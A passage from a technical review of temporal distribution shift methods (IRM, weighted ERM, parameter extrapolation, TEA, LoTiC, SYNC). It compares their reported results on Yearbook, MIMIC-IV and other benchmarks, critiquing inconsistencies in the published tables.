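Lin and colleagues copied the other methods' Yearbook scores from Wild-Time instead of rerunning the methods. They label the two columns as in-distribution and OOD accuracy, but in Wild-Time these numbers are the average accuracy over all test years and the accuracy in the worst test year. CIL's own figures are presumably also average and worst-year accuracies, since methods on this dataset usually score above 95% in-distribution.

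| Method | Average over test years | Worst test year |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.5% | 63.1% |
| IRM | 80.5% | 64.4% |
| Fine-tuning on each year in turn | 82.0% | 69.6% |
| LISA | 83.7% | 68.5% |
| Stochastic weight averaging | 84.3% | 67.9% |
| CIL | 82.9% | 71.2% |

(LISA trains on blends of examples that share a label, and stochastic weight averaging averages a network's parameters over the course of training.)

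In the preprint, Lin and colleagues write that CIL beats ERM by 13% and IRMv1 by 5% on this dataset. In the table, the margins are 8.1 and 6.8 points in the worst year, and 3.4 and 2.4 points on average. The sentence probably describes the server-load experiment, where CIL leads by 13.9 and 4.8 points.

In the worst year, CIL beats fine-tuning, the next-best method, by 1.6 points. The standard deviation for fine-tuning is 3.4 points, and Lin and colleagues report none for CIL, so this lead could easily be due to chance. LISA and weight averaging both have higher average accuracy than CIL. The comparison with IRM is also uneven, because CIL used a penalty weight of 100, while IRM kept the benchmark's weight of 1. The two penalties have different units, but only CIL's weight was chosen by people trying to make the method work.

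### Hospital records from 2008 to 2019

A clinical study gives a more careful test of IRM on dated records. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, used intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-IV, with one admission per patient. Four hours after admission, a neural network had to predict four outcomes:

- death in hospital within seven days;
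- a stay of more than three further days;
- the start of invasive ventilation within 24 hours;
- sepsis within seven days.

Guo and colleagues used the periods 2008–2010, 2011–2013 and 2014–2016 as training environments and tested on 2017–2019. Besides IRM, they tried group DRO and three methods that make the distributions of features or predictions similar across periods. In a separate experiment, they also gave those three methods unlabelled data from the test period. They trained 20 networks for each method and outcome, and chose the penalty strengths using held-out patients from 2014–2016, the last training period.

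The records contained a shift that affected the models. The effect was largest for sepsis, where the AUC of an ERM model trained on data from 2008–2010 dropped by 0.090 in 2017–2019.

Guo and colleagues found that adding the data from 2011–2016 and retraining with ERM improved the AUC by up to 0.049, depending on the outcome. A model trained on data from 2017–2019 had an AUC up to 0.071 higher than the retrained model. This left a gap for the invariance methods to close, at least for sepsis and long stays. The shift was smaller for mortality and ventilation.

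None of the methods closed the gap. Some were significantly better than ERM trained on the same years and others significantly worse, but Guo and colleagues judged all the differences to be small. They report AUC differences from −0.003 to 0.050. Since they conclude that the methods failed to improve robustness, 0.050 is presumably a drop in AUC relative to ERM.

Guo and colleagues' selection procedure tended to pick penalty weights so small that they hardly affected training. The team therefore also tried larger weights, which did not help. This makes the study stronger evidence against IRM than Wild-Time, where the penalty weight was always 1.

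They translate the sepsis results into 100 consecutive patients, of whom 11 develop sepsis, with an alert whenever the predicted risk is above 10%:

| Training data | Test period | Missed cases of sepsis | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

All four rows use ERM. A distribution-matching method trained on data from 2008–2016, with 1,500 unlabelled patients from the test period, missed 3 cases and gave 28 false alarms, one fewer than ERM trained on the same years.

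IRM may have failed partly because there were so few environments. Three periods can rule out only a few spurious features, even with thousands of patients in each. Some shifts also violate IRM's assumption without involving any spurious feature. In the study, 12.7% of the patients in the sepsis task developed sepsis in 2008–2010 and 10.2% in 2011–2013. Suppose a warning sign always appears in 65% of patients who develop sepsis and 28% of those who don't. The probability that a patient with the sign develops sepsis is then 25% in the first period and 21% in the second. IRM would treat this sign as unstable, although only the frequency of sepsis has changed. Label proportions also change over time in every Wild-Time dataset.

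The two studies of MIMIC-IV differ on how much mortality prediction worsens over time. In Wild-Time, ERM's AUC falls from 90.9 to 72.9, while Guo and colleagues found little shift. They predicted a slightly different outcome and used laboratory results, prescriptions and demographic data as well as diagnosis and procedure codes. The Wild-Time model receives only the codes, so a change in coding practice would affect it much more. The severity of a temporal shift can therefore depend on the inputs as much as on the period.

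Guo and colleagues suggest using medical knowledge about which relations are likely to last. For example, the effect of a disease on a patient's outcome may be more stable than the policy for prescribing a drug. This knowledge would supply some of the information that a model trained with an invariance penalty otherwise has to learn from a few periods of data.

### Later applied work

Some later clinical studies seek robustness through pretraining instead. EHR foundation models are networks trained on large collections of unlabelled health records and then adapted to a particular prediction task. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* examines whether their performance declines less over time. As an example of the problem, it cites a widely used sepsis model that was developed on data from 2013–2015 and produced many spurious alerts at a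 Michigan hospital in 2018–2019.

Some work in this field still uses invariance. *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records*, for example, combines artificially generated data with representations meant to be causal and invariant. It cites an earlier study in which domain-generalisation methods helped predict readmission of diabetic patients across hospitals and populations. Hospitals are separate environments with known boundaries, so that result does not carry over directly to gradual change within one hospital.

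Papers on other methods also use the sliding-window version of IRM as a baseline, including *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024), which deals with tabular data that drifts over time. These comparisons are a fair test of IRM only if the penalty weight and the windows suit the new data.

*Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) takes models trained on Yearbook with IRM and other Wild-Time methods and fine-tunes them with time-dependent weights. This improved accuracy for most methods but made little difference for group DRO and one self-supervised method. The paper attributes the gain to shifts that remain after the original training. More generally, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) point out in *Temporal Generalization* that the future can differ from the past in any way, without access to future data or strong assumptions about how the data change. Invariance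 is one such assumption, and past data can show that it held but not that it will continue to hold.

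## How methods that follow the drift compare

An invariance penalty discourages a model from using any feature whose relation to the label has changed. If the change is slow or regular, the feature may still be useful, and a model can track the change instead. Some methods give recent data more weight, which assumes that the near future resembles the recent past. Others forecast the model's parameters, which assumes that the parameters move along a regular path. Others separate fixed causes from evolving ones, which assumes that both can be distinguished from spurious features in the data.

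### Giving recent data more weight

Weighted ERM minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_k \hat{R}_{T+1-k}(f),$$

where $T$ is the latest period, $\hat{R}_t$ is the average loss on the data from period $t$, and the weights $\beta_k$ are non-negative and sum to 1. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* derives the best weights under a model of random change and calls the method RIDER. The model divides all possible examples into $m$ small cells. In period $t$, the probability of each cell is its probability in a fixed parent distribution, multiplied by a random factor $W_t$. The factors are independent between cells but may be correlated over time.

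The excess risk in the next period, meaning the risk above the lowest one achievable, is then on average proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(W_{T+1} - \sum_k \beta_k W_{T+1-k}\right)^2\right] + \sum_k \beta_k^2\, \frac{m}{n_{T+1-k}},$$

where $n_t$ is the number of examples from period $t$. The first term measures how much the weighted past differs from the next period, so it usually favours recent data. The second term is sampling noise, which favours using all the data.

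For example, suppose there are two past periods of equal size, and $W_t$ has variance 1 and a correlation of $0.9^h$ between periods $h$ steps apart. The best weight on the latest period is 95% with no sampling noise, 72.5% if $m/n$ is 0.1, and 54% if $m/n$ is 1.

Familiar rules are limiting cases of the same formula. If sampling noise dominates, ordinary pooling is best. If drift dominates and the factors follow a first-order autoregressive process with correlation $\varphi$, the latest period gets a weight of about $\varphi$, and the rest is spread evenly over the whole window. A slightly richer process adds weights that decline exponentially with age. Old data keep some value even without sampling noise, because distributions in the model keep returning towards the parent.

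A steady trend breaks that assumption, and the method is meant for the shifts that remain after one has accounted for predictable trends. In the earlier example, a coefficient rises from 1.0 to 2.0 in training and is 2.1 in the test slice. No set of non-negative weights gives a coefficient above 2.0, but weights of 2 on the last training slice and $-1$ on the one before would give exactly 2.1.

RIDER can estimate its weights by checking how well past averages of the input variables predict later ones. This works because RIDER assumes that every part of the distribution drifts in the same way, so the drift in the inputs also indicates how fast the relation between inputs and label drifts. IRM assumes nearly the opposite, that some relation does not drift at all.

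The weighted fine-tuning on Yearbook described earlier, which retrained a model on top of each network's features, raised accuracy from 80.9% to 84.0% for ERM and from 78.0% to 80.2% for IRM. IRM's features with weighting were slightly less accurate than ERM without it. The comparison does not include retraining with equal weights, so some of the gain may come from the retraining itself.

A second experiment tested predictions of the next day's volatility for 15 stock indices, with weekly updates from 2006 to 2012. RIDER had a lower error than pooling or using only the last ten weeks. It performed about the same as ordinary exponential weighting, so in this case the theory mainly explains why an existing rule works.

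### Forecasting parameters from past models

Madaan and colleagues tested whether a sequence of past models is enough to build a better one for the future. In each period they fine-tuned the previous model on the new data and saved its parameters $\theta_t$. They then compared four ways of using the saved parameters, without access to future data or stored past data:

- keep the latest model, $\theta_t$;
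- average the saved models;
- shrink the latest parameters slightly, to $\alpha\theta_t$ with $\alpha$ below 1;
- extrapolate to $\theta_t + \alpha(\theta_t - \theta_{t-1})$.

To choose $\alpha$, they looked for the value that would have worked best one step earlier. This avoids tuning on the future.

There were six tasks. For two of them, language models with 70 million and 770 million parameters had to predict or summarise news from 2012–2016, with monthly updates. The other four came from Wild-Time. These are the average accuracies over the following ten years for Yearbook, three for HuffPost and six for the other two:

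| Method | Yearbook | HuffPost | Paper titles | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | 92.6% | 70.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% |
| Average of past models | 87.3% | 68.8% | 41.1% | 28.6% |
| Extrapolation | 81.8% | 66.3% | 40.7% | 12.5% |
| ERM on all past data | 92.1% | 69.4% | 42.8% | 32.8% |
| IRM | 90.2% | 68.3% | 39.4% | 30.5% |

Averaging and extrapolation were worse than the latest model on all four. Shrinking made almost no difference here, but it helped a little on news. When the 70-million-parameter model summarised news from the next two years, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 7.58 with the latest parameters, 7.56 after shrinking and 9.27 after extrapolation.

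Some entries in the table are doubtful. On the Yearbook and paper-title tasks, IRM has exactly the same scores and standard deviations as a method for sequential learning, so one set is probably a copying error. On the other two tasks, IRM scores 1.1 and 2.3 points below ERM, again with a penalty weight of 1. For extrapolation on satellite images, the reported worst-case accuracy is higher than the average, which is impossible.

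Madaan and colleagues also tuned the extrapolation step on future news data to find the best value in hindsight. It was often below 1 and sometimes negative. One reason is that neural networks with different parameters can compute the same function, so part of the change in parameters between two saved models is unrelated to drift. Extrapolation worked well in a simulated linear regression, where the coefficients are unique, but failed for a small neural network on the same data.

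Noise in the saved models has a similar effect. Suppose the true parameter moves by $d$ in each period, and each saved estimate has an independent error with variance $s^2$. The step that minimises the expected squared error is

$$\alpha = \frac{d^2 - s^2}{d^2 + 2s^2}.$$

This is 1 without noise and 0 when $s = d$. When noise dominates, it is close to $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, which amounts to averaging the last two models. In the rising-coefficient example with a noise variance of 1 and 100 examples per slice, $s$ and $d$ are both about 0.1, so no extrapolation step improves on the latest estimate.

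A straight line fitted through all eleven estimates would do better, because its forecast has no bias and a variance of only about $0.42s^2$. The weakness comes from extrapolating from two noisy points, and a method can avoid it by fitting the right form of trend to the whole record.

### Two methods that report gains

Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, propose a way of averaging models called TEA:

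1. Train a base model with ERM on all past periods.
2. Fine-tune it on each period in turn, from the latest to the earliest, while limiting how far the parameters move. This gives one "expert" per period.
3. Describe each expert's difference from the base model with a few numbers, and forecast those numbers for the future period.
4. Average the experts' parameters, with more weight on experts closer to the forecast.

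The weights are non-negative, so TEA interpolates between past models and uses the forecast only to set their weights. Over seven image and text benchmarks, its average accuracy on future periods was 75.8%, compared with 72.7% for ERM and 69.2% for IRM. IRM was below ERM on six of the benchmarks and 6.1 points above it on Yearbook, where the training data ran to 1993. Every other method in the comparison also beat ERM on Yearbook by at least 2.7 points, so the ERM baseline was probably weak there.

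The latest expert alone averaged 74.1%, achieving about half of TEA's 3.1-point gain over ERM. An existing method that averages models without regard to time also reached 74.1%, based on its results on the individual benchmarks. Averaging and recency therefore each seem to help, and TEA combines them.

Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, propose LoTiC, which builds time into the model. It starts from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that leaves a pretrained weight matrix unchanged and adds a product of two thin matrices, $BA$. LoTiC puts a small square matrix between them:

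$$\Delta W_t = B F_t A, \qquad F_t = \exp(tM).$$

$B$, $A$ and $M$ are the same for all periods, and only the small core $F_t$ changes. Training fits them to all past periods together, so inserting a later $t$ gives a model for a future period.

LoTiC had the best result in 14 of 15 combinations of dataset and pretrained network, with networks ranging from 66 million to 8 billion parameters. The largest gains were on synthetic data. When two crescent-shaped classes rotated by 18° per period, LoTiC's error with the smallest network was 0.6%, compared with 18.5% for ERM. A matrix exponential can represent a steady rotation exactly, so this task suits the method unusually well. The gains over ERM on real text were smaller, from 0.3 to 2.8 points on HuffPost and from 0.9 to 4.8 points on paper titles.

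The form of $F_t$ matters on recorded data too. On Yearbook, with the smaller of two image networks, the exponential form had an error of 9.3%. Replacing it with a recurrent network raised the error to 12.9%, worse than the 11.7% from ordinary sequential fine-tuning.

### Why the studies disagree

The three studies share several datasets, and each includes a model fine-tuned on one period after another, which Madaan and colleagues call the latest model. The table gives each method's difference in accuracy from that baseline, in percentage points. The TEA results are for the version that receives periods in sequence, and the LoTiC results are for the smallest network tested on each dataset.

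| Method | Yearbook | HuffPost | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average (Madaan and colleagues) | −5.3 | −1.8 | −6.2 |
| Extrapolation (Madaan and colleagues) | −10.8 | −4.3 | −6.6 |
| TEA (Liu and colleagues) | +0.6 | +0.4 | +1.8 |
| LoTiC (Cai and colleagues) | +2.4 | +0.7 | +5.1 |

The choice of tasks therefore cannot fully explain the conflict, because the signs differ even on the same datasets. LoTiC's largest gains came from constructed rotations, but TEA's did not.

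Access to past data is a more important difference. Madaan and colleagues allow only saved parameters and the newest data. TEA keeps 10% of the data from every past period, even in its sequential version, and uses it to fine-tune its experts from a base model already trained on every period. LoTiC fits the shared $B$ and $A$ to all the data from every period. Madaan and colleagues also keep neighbouring models close together by starting each one from the previous one, but their plain average gives models trained only on the early periods as much weight as the latest.

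TEA also relies on change being smooth. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the order of the training periods, its accuracy fell from 62.5% to 60.9% on satellite images and from 96.0% to 95.5% on Yearbook. In both cases, this left it level with the averaging method that ignores time.

Sequential fine-tuning does not compare consistently with ERM across studies. With the same pretrained text network, it beat ERM on paper titles by 4.5 points in Madaan and colleagues' experiments but lost by 2.8 points in Cai and colleagues', possibly because the latter used only 170,000 of about two million titles. Pooling is more valuable when there are fewer examples per year, as RIDER's formula predicts. With Cai and colleagues' largest network, however, sequential fine-tuning was the best method on this task, 0.8 points ahead of LoTiC.

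Cai and colleagues also tested a version of TEA that adapts only the LoRA parameters. It beat ERM on paper titles with all three networks but did worse than ERM on Yearbook with both image networks. TEA's advantage is therefore less general than its original results suggest.

The studies' findings are compatible. Saved parameters alone do not seem to be enough to forecast better than the latest model, but modest gains on recorded data look possible with past data and a suitable assumption about how the model changes.

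### Separating fixed causes from evolving ones

The linear decomposition described earlier splits regression coefficients into a fixed and a changing part. *Learning Time-Aware Causal Representation for Model Generalization in Evolving Domains* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with neural networks. Its causal model divides the input into four kinds of factor: fixed causes of the label, evolving causes, fixed spurious factors and evolving spurious factors. The label depends on both kinds of cause and on a "drift factor", which represents changes in how the causes affect the label. IRM does not allow for such changes.

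Their method, SYNC, trains several parts together:

1. One encoder extracts fixed factors from each input, and another extracts evolving factors, using a recurrent network that carries information from earlier periods.
2. A penalty reduces the information that the two sets of factors share.
3. A learned mask keeps the fixed factors that are most similar for examples of the same class in neighbouring periods. A second mask keeps the evolving factors that best match these within a period.
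4. Another recurrent network models the drift factor, and the classifier uses it together with the selected factors.

He and colleagues prove that training leads to the best causal predictor in each period, but the proof assumes that, within a class, causal factors resemble one another more than they resemble spurious factors. The selection in step 3 can go wrong on Colored MNIST. Two images with the same label, one from each training environment, have the same colour 74% of the time ($0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1$), but their digits come from the same half, 0–4 or 5–9, only 62.5% of the time. Selecting what is most similar within a class would therefore favour colour.

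The experiments used seven datasets and chose settings on periods between the training and test periods, which suits gradual shift better than using held-out data from the training years. V-REx was not among the 20 methods that He and colleagues compared with SYNC. The average accuracies over the test periods were:

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | SYNC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (constructed) | 49.9% | 51.3% | 84.7% |
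| Sine (constructed) | 63.0% | 63.2% | 76.1% |
| Rotated digits (constructed) | 43.6% | 39.0% | 50.8% |
| Yearbook portraits | 87.8% | 85.4% | 90.8% |
| Traffic cameras | 66.3% | 60.6% | 72.2% |
| Power supply | 71.0% | 70.8% | 71.7% |
| Online news | 65.9% | 64.5% | 65.6% |

SYNC leads ERM by 9.2 points on average, but by only 2.3 points on the four recorded datasets. It also has the advantage of updating its internal state at test time from the unlabelled inputs of each new period. Part of its lead comes from following the drift, since the best competing method, which models drift without separating causes from spurious factors, averaged 71.9% over the seven datasets, against 73.1% for SYNC.

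In the worst test period, SYNC averaged 63.4% accuracy, IRM 52.7% and ERM 51.9%. He and colleagues suggest that invariant representations can provide a stable lower limit on performance. For IRM, only the traffic camera data support this, with worst-period accuracy of 43.1% compared with 29.9% for ERM. On the other six datasets, IRM was no better than ERM. The traffic data contain a plausible spurious feature, since most pictures with vehicles were taken by day and most without them in the evening or at night.

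### Which drift favours which strategy

An example with coloured digits shows how the best strategy depends on the form of the drift. Suppose shape always agrees with the label 75% of the time, while colour's reliability falls steadily from 90% to 80% over the training record. The table compares a model that uses the relationship between colour and label in the latest data, one that extrapolates the trend in colour's reliability, and one that uses only shape, as a model trained with a successful invariance penalty would. None of them receives new labels after training.

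| Colour's reliability at test time | Latest data | Forecast | Shape only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79%, soon after training | 79% | 79% | 75% |
| 10%, after the trend has continued | 10% | 90% | 75% |
| 10%, after a sudden reversal | 10% | 10% | 75% |

Recent data are enough if the drift is slow and the model will soon be retrained. Forecasting works better over long periods if the trend continues, because the model can learn to predict the opposite of what colour suggests. In this example, however, the trend would have to continue for seven times the length of the training record to reach 10%. An invariance penalty is the best choice when a spurious relation may reverse without warning and another feature remains reliable.

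When the effect of a real cause evolves, a strong IRMv1 penalty discards that cause, so methods that separate fixed from evolving causes are more useful. These methods need a way to recognise the causes, and either data from close to the time of prediction or a regular pattern of change. If an effect only fluctuates around a stable average, pooling or exponential weighting can estimate that average without meeting these requirements.
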